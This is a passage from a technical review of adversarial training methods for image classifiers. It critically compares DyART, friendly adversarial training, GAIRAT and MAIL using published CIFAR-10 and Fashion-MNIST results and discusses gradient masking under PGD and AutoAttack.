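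The preference for small margins probably explains little of the gain over MMA. With the settings behind the table, α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, an image with a margin just below r₀ still has 83% of the weight of an image on the boundary. In the experiments with the other normalisation layer, Xu and colleagues also tried α = 0, which weights all margins below r₀ equally. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 49.7% with α = 0 and 50.0% with α = 8, compared with 38.6% for MMA. The exponential weighting raised accuracy without an attack by 1.8 points. Most of the robustness gain must come from DyART's other changes, such as the correct scaling of each margin's gradient or the different search for boundary points.

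### Simple and complex methods compared

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tried to find out which parts of DyART matter. They started from a simpler loss that Elsayed and colleagues proposed in 2018. This loss applies a hinge to the linear estimate of the margin (the logit margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient) and needs no attack during training. To save computation, it treats the denominator as a constant when updating the weights.

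Brooks and colleagues added parts of DyART to this loss and trained a VGG-16, an older and simpler network, on CIFAR-10. The table gives results at 8/255 for the version of each method that did best against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

| Training | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple margin loss | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Simple loss after ordinary training | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
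| The same with exponential cost | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.13% |
| Simple loss with FAB distances | 85.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
| FAB distances to the smooth boundary | 85.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

Under Auto-PGD alone, the simple loss with an exponential cost looks far more robust than DyART. The full AutoAttack removes almost all of that robustness, so the network was masking its gradients. A likely cause is very large logits, which make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. When the denominator of the estimated margin stays constant, each update raises the estimate by raising the logit margin, whether or not the boundary moves.

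Brooks and colleagues conclude that starting with ordinary training and penalizing small margins more heavily improve robustness, while more accurate distances do not necessarily help. These conclusions rest on the Auto-PGD column. Under AutoAttack, every version of the simple loss has essentially no robustness, so the experiment gives no basis for ranking these additions.

They also attribute DyART's robustness to its accurate margin gradient. This is plausible, but no version of the simple loss combined the exponential cost with FAB distances and the smooth boundary, so DyART differs from each version in more than the gradient. DyART also lost 16 points of accuracy on unperturbed images. The comparison didn't include a network trained on PGD examples, so we can't tell whether a fixed budget would have done better on the same VGG-16.

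## Friendly and geometry-aware training: using the number of steps to the boundary

MMA training and DyART run a separate search for each image's margin. Two other methods keep the fixed budget of PGD training and use the number of attack steps before the first misclassification as a rough indication of the margin. Friendly adversarial training stops the attack at about that point. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) lets the attack finish but gives more weight to images that were misclassified after fewer steps.

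### Stopping the attack early

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argued that a network should not learn from the perturbation with the highest loss. If the budget allows an error, they want the perturbation with the lowest loss among those that the classifier gets wrong by at least a small amount. If the budget allows no error, they still want the highest loss. Their method approximates this with a small change to PGD:

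```
δ ← 0
for each step from 1 to K:
    if the classifier errs on x + δ:
        if τ = 0: stop
        τ ← τ − 1
    δ ← δ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x + δ)
    δ ← project δ onto the budget ε
return δ
```

The setting τ is the number of extra steps after the first error. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives the same rule as a formula: if the first error comes after step t, the attack takes min(t + τ, K) steps. With τ = K, the method is ordinary PGD training.

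In the earlier two-dimensional example, the margin at the origin is 0.87. PGD starting from (0, 0.1), with an l2 budget of 2 and steps of 0.3, first causes an error at its fourth step.

| Perturbation | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful one | 0.87 | 0 |
| PGD stopped at the first error | 1.23 | −0.41 |
| PGD run to the end | 2 | −3.25 |

Stopping early removes most of the overshoot, but the perturbation is still 41% longer than the margin.

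### The argument about mixed classes

Zhang and colleagues stop the attack early because images perturbed far past the boundary end up among the ordinary images of another class. The network then has to give different labels to inputs that it represents in nearly the same way. They call this cross-over mixture.

To illustrate this mixing of classes, Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the output of its seventh layer in two dimensions. The unperturbed images formed two separate groups. After 20 steps of PGD the groups overlapped heavily, and with early stopping they overlapped much less. Only one layer follows the seventh, however, so images that the network misclassifies must already resemble the other class there. The plot therefore shows how far each attack moves images past the boundary, but doesn't establish that the mixing harms training.

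Training with larger budgets is a better test. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of ResNet-18s trained with ordinary PGD dropped sharply once ε exceeded about 0.06 (15/255). Friendly training kept working at larger budgets, although with τ = 3 it also got worse above 0.09. Ding and colleagues had avoided a similar failure by raising ε gradually. Friendly training has a comparable effect without a schedule, because its attacks are short while the network is weak and get longer as errors become harder to find. The shorter attacks also save computation.

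As τ increased, accuracy without an attack kept falling, while robust accuracy stopped improving at about τ = 2. Zhang and colleagues recommend values from 0 to 3.

### Accuracy with and without an attack

The table gives their main CIFAR-10 results. The first three rows are for a WideResNet-32-10 and the others for a WideResNet-34-10. The last column is for a version of PGD that uses Carlini and Wagner's loss instead of cross-entropy.

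| Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini and Wagner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Friendly, ε = 8/255 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| Friendly, ε = 16/255 | 87.0% | 49.9% | 48.7% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.6% | 54.5% |
| Friendly TRADES, ε = 8/255 | 86.6% | 56.0% | 54.3% |
| Friendly TRADES, ε = 16/255 | 84.4% | 57.1% | 54.4% |

At the usual training budget, friendly training raised accuracy on unperturbed images by about 2 points with almost no change in robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a network can become robust without losing accuracy. However, they took the figures for PGD training and TRADES from earlier papers, and later comparisons are less favourable to friendly training.

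One of these comes from *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which introduced GAIRAT and was written by largely the same team. With the weights from the end of training, PGD training and friendly training had nearly equal robust accuracy, at 46.1% and 45.8% under five runs of 40 PGD steps. But PGD training loses robustness on new images late in training. With the saved weights that did best against 20-step PGD, PGD training reached 51.3% under the 40-step attack and friendly training reached 46.1%.

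The difference under AutoAttack is smaller. In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured the accuracy of a WideResNet-32-10 under AutoAttack as 47.5% with friendly training and 48.5% with PGD training. Without an attack, accuracy was 89.7% and 87.8%, respectively. Friendly training gave up about one point of robustness for about two points of accuracy without an attack, a trade-off that may be worthwhile.

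### Weighting images by the number of steps

GAIRAT starts from the premise that even large networks can't fit all their adversarial examples. As training goes on, PGD fails on more and more of the training images. GAIRAT argues that these "guarded" images come to dominate the updates, so images near the boundary have too little influence. It also argues that the loss alone does not correct this, because training on high-loss perturbations teaches the network to prevent high losses, which makes the loss a poorer guide to which images matter.

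GAIRAT therefore multiplies each perturbed image's loss by a weight. It runs K steps of PGD and counts the steps, κ, that begin with a correct classification. If the attack crosses the boundary once and stays across, κ is the number of steps to the first error. The weight is

w = [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))] / 2,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. A larger λ makes the weights more equal, and an infinite λ gives ordinary PGD training. The main CIFAR-10 experiments used K = 10 and λ = 0. For an image that crosses after one step,

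w = [1 + tanh(4)] / 2 ≈ 0.9997,

and for one that crosses after nine steps,

w = [1 + tanh(−4)] / 2 ≈ 0.0003.

The first image counts about 3,000 times as much as the second. Most of the change happens in the middle of the range:

| Steps to the first error | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9997 |
| 4 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 0.0003 |
| 10, or no error | 0.00005 |

GAIRAT then divides the weights by their sum over the batch. Suppose PGD makes the network misclassify 10 of the 128 images in a batch at the first step and never succeeds on the other 118. The 10 images then receive more than 99.9% of the total weight, so they determine nearly the whole update. The first 60 of the 120 training epochs used equal weights because the step counts mean little for an untrained network.

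### The logit-scaling attack

In its first results, GAIRAT had a robust accuracy of 53.8% under 20 steps of PGD, using the weights from the end of training. This was 7 points above PGD training, and GAIRAT lost only about 1 point of accuracy on unperturbed images. Its robust accuracy levelled off as the number of PGD steps increased from 10 to 100.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, changed the attack only by multiplying the logits by a constant before the softmax while computing the PGD gradient. They then tested the perturbed images on the unmodified network. The table compares the published results with theirs for a constant of 10. They retrained the GAIRAT network on CIFAR-10 alone, so the published GAIRAT result and theirs may come from different weights.

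| Training | PGD, 20 steps | Same, logits × 10 | PGD, 5 runs of 40 steps | Same, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.7% | 52.6% | 46.1% | 50.0% |
| Friendly | 46.8% | 68.6% | 45.8% | 69.3% |
| GAIRAT | 53.8% | 43.9% | 50.3% | 43.3% |

Scaling weakened the attack on the other two networks but lowered GAIRAT's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD by about 10 points. If we take the lowest accuracy for each network, GAIRAT falls from first place to last, so most of its apparent gain came from errors that PGD missed. Hitaj and colleagues diagnosed a subtle form of gradient masking but noted that GAIRAT kept some robustness, since no attack they tried brought its accuracy near zero.

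Hitaj and colleagues attribute the attack's success to a stronger gradient, but a change in the gradient's direction is a more likely cause, because PGD uses only the gradient's signs. Cross-entropy pushes the image towards all the wrong classes at once, in proportion to their probabilities. If two wrong classes have logits of 0.8 and 0.5, they receive 57% and 43% of the push. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes the shares to 95% and 5%, so the attack concentrates on the wrong class with the highest logit, as it would if its loss were the logit margin.

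An appendix to the original GAIRAT paper gives a similar warning. It reports that robust accuracy dropped to around 40% under Carlini and Wagner's attack for both GAIRAT and PGD training, and attributes the drop to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing. Wang and colleagues later found the drop only for GAIRAT. On a ResNet-18, GAIRAT had 39.9% robust accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack, while PGD training had 51.6%, higher than its accuracy under the PGD attack.

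The paper also reports 59.6% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network trained with 500,000 additional images. This result doesn't support the GAIRAT loss, because the network also trained on examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack. Those examples had the most weight for images that were hard to break with PGD. The network's accuracy was also only 0.1 percentage points higher than that of the existing method it built on.

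GAIRAT's weights may themselves encourage gradient masking. Once ten steps of PGD fail on an image, it has almost no influence on training. Its weight is the same whether its margin has grown or the attack has become less effective on it.

### Weights from probability margins

Three of GAIRAT's six designers joined Wang and colleagues in proposing a replacement, called margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL). It replaces the step count with a probability margin, PM, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes. The weight, before division by the batch average, is

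w = 1 / (1 + exp(γ(PM − β))),

so it falls as the probability margin rises. The constant β sets the probability margin at which the weight is one half, and γ sets how quickly the weight changes around that point. When Wang and colleagues combined MAIL with TRADES, they used γ = 2 and β = 0. An image with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for the top two classes then has a weight of 0.40 if the classifier is right and 0.60 if it is wrong. The largest possible weight is about 7 times the smallest, compared with about 22,000 times in GAIRAT.

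The table gives their results for a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini and Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.8% | 49.4% | 53.4% | 48.5% |
| GAIRAT | 86.3% | 58.7% | 45.6% | 40.3% |
| MAIL with PGD training | 84.8% | 58.9% | 51.3% | 47.1% |
| TRADES | 86.4% | 54.9% | 56.2% | 53.4% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 84.0% | 57.4% | 56.2% | 53.9% |

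AutoAttack confirms the pattern seen with the logit-scaling attack. GAIRAT is 9 points better than PGD training under the PGD attack but 8 points worse under AutoAttack. On a ResNet-18, it was almost 12 points worse.

MAIL avoids most of this loss, but there is little evidence that weighting helps at all. Combined with PGD training, MAIL was slightly less robust under AutoAttack than PGD training with equal weights on both networks. Combined with TRADES, it gained 0.5 points under AutoAttack on the WideResNet and 2.5 on the ResNet-18, but lost more than 2 points of accuracy without an attack on each network. Wang and colleagues recommend the TRADES version as the default.

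MAIL with PGD training also scores almost 12 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, compared with 1 point for PGD training alone. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) found that robust accuracy tended to fall for both GAIRAT and MAIL as the attack multiplied the logits by larger constants. So MAIL seems to share some of GAIRAT's weakness.

A probability margin isn't a distance either, because it depends on the scale of the logits. Wang and colleagues describe the margin as independent of the attack's path, which is true of the version they compute on the original image. The version they used for their main results depends on the point where PGD ends, so it is still affected by how well the attack worked.

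### Do steps measure distance?

GAIRAT estimates the distance to the boundary as κ times the step size. In its main experiments the step size was 0.007 and the perturbation budget was 0.031, so PGD could reach the edge of the l-infinity ball at its fifth step. For an image that crosses the boundary after nine steps (κ = 9), the estimate is 0.063, about twice the largest perturbation the attack could make. A first error at either step 5 or step 9 shows only that the margin is at most 0.031, yet GAIRAT gives an image that crosses at step 5 about 1,500 times the weight of one that crosses at step 9.

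Later steps mostly rearrange a perturbation that is already as large as the budget allows. In *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023), the share of pixel values at the limit rose from 74.5% after three steps of PGD to 86.9% after seven, while the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell from 46.7% to 43.2%. An error that appears only at a late step may therefore mean that the right direction was hard to find, not that the boundary is far away.

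In the two-dimensional example, the step count changes with the budget and the starting point even though the input and its margin of 0.87 stay the same. All four runs use steps of 0.3.

| Start | Budget | First error |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.1) | 2 | step 4 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.9 | step 7 |
| (0, 0) | 2 | step 4 |
| (0, 0) | 0.9 | never |

Wang and colleagues found a real case like the one in the last row. On one image, PGD almost stopped making progress at step 14 and had caused no error after 50 steps, so the image would count as very robust under GAIRAT's measure. A version of PGD with momentum and an adjustable step size caused an error after about 15 steps. Wang and colleagues also object that the count takes few values and that the highest value includes both robust and vulnerable images. It even includes images that are first misclassified at the tenth and last step, because GAIRAT's algorithm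 doesn't check the classification after that step.

An early error is more informative. If the attack starts at the original image and succeeds after one step of 0.007, the margin is at most 0.007. The step count is therefore better at identifying images with small margins than at ranking the rest. Friendly training depends on the count less than GAIRAT does, because it uses the count only to decide when to stop the attack.

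### Steps to failure on Fashion-MNIST

A study from August 2026 tested the step count as a way of comparing networks instead of images. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Dhairysheel Durgule trained a network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST in three ways and measured robust accuracy under three runs of 20-step PGD:

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
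| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

For each network, Durgule then recorded every step of a single PGD run with a budget of 0.1 on 3,000 images that the network classified correctly. The average loss hardly separated the two adversarially trained networks, differing by only 0.05 at the last step. Gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradients at successive steps, was misleading, averaging 0.76 at the first step for the network trained with ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the more robust one.

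The number of steps to failure separated the networks best. The ordinary network mostly failed at the first step. The network trained with ε = 0.1 failed at steps throughout the run, while the one trained with ε = 0.2 still classified many images correctly after all 20 steps. Durgule concludes that the timing of errors reflects robustness more directly than the loss or the gradients do.

The comparison is a less fair test of the loss than it appears. The recorded attacks used a budget of 0.1, at which the two adversarially trained networks are almost equally robust, so we should expect similar losses. The 60-point difference in their robust accuracy is at a budget of 0.2. The accuracies also imply that at least about 85% of correctly classified images on the less robust network, and 89% on the other, survive the attack at 0.1, so the step counts shouldn't differ greatly either.

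Steps to failure also has a built-in advantage, because the share of images that survive every step is the robust accuracy among correctly classified images. The attacks also began at random points, usually near the edge of the budget, so a failure at the first step doesn't imply a tiny margin. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* acknowledges that one small network and one greyscale dataset can't support general claims, and that a stronger test such as AutoAttack is still needed.
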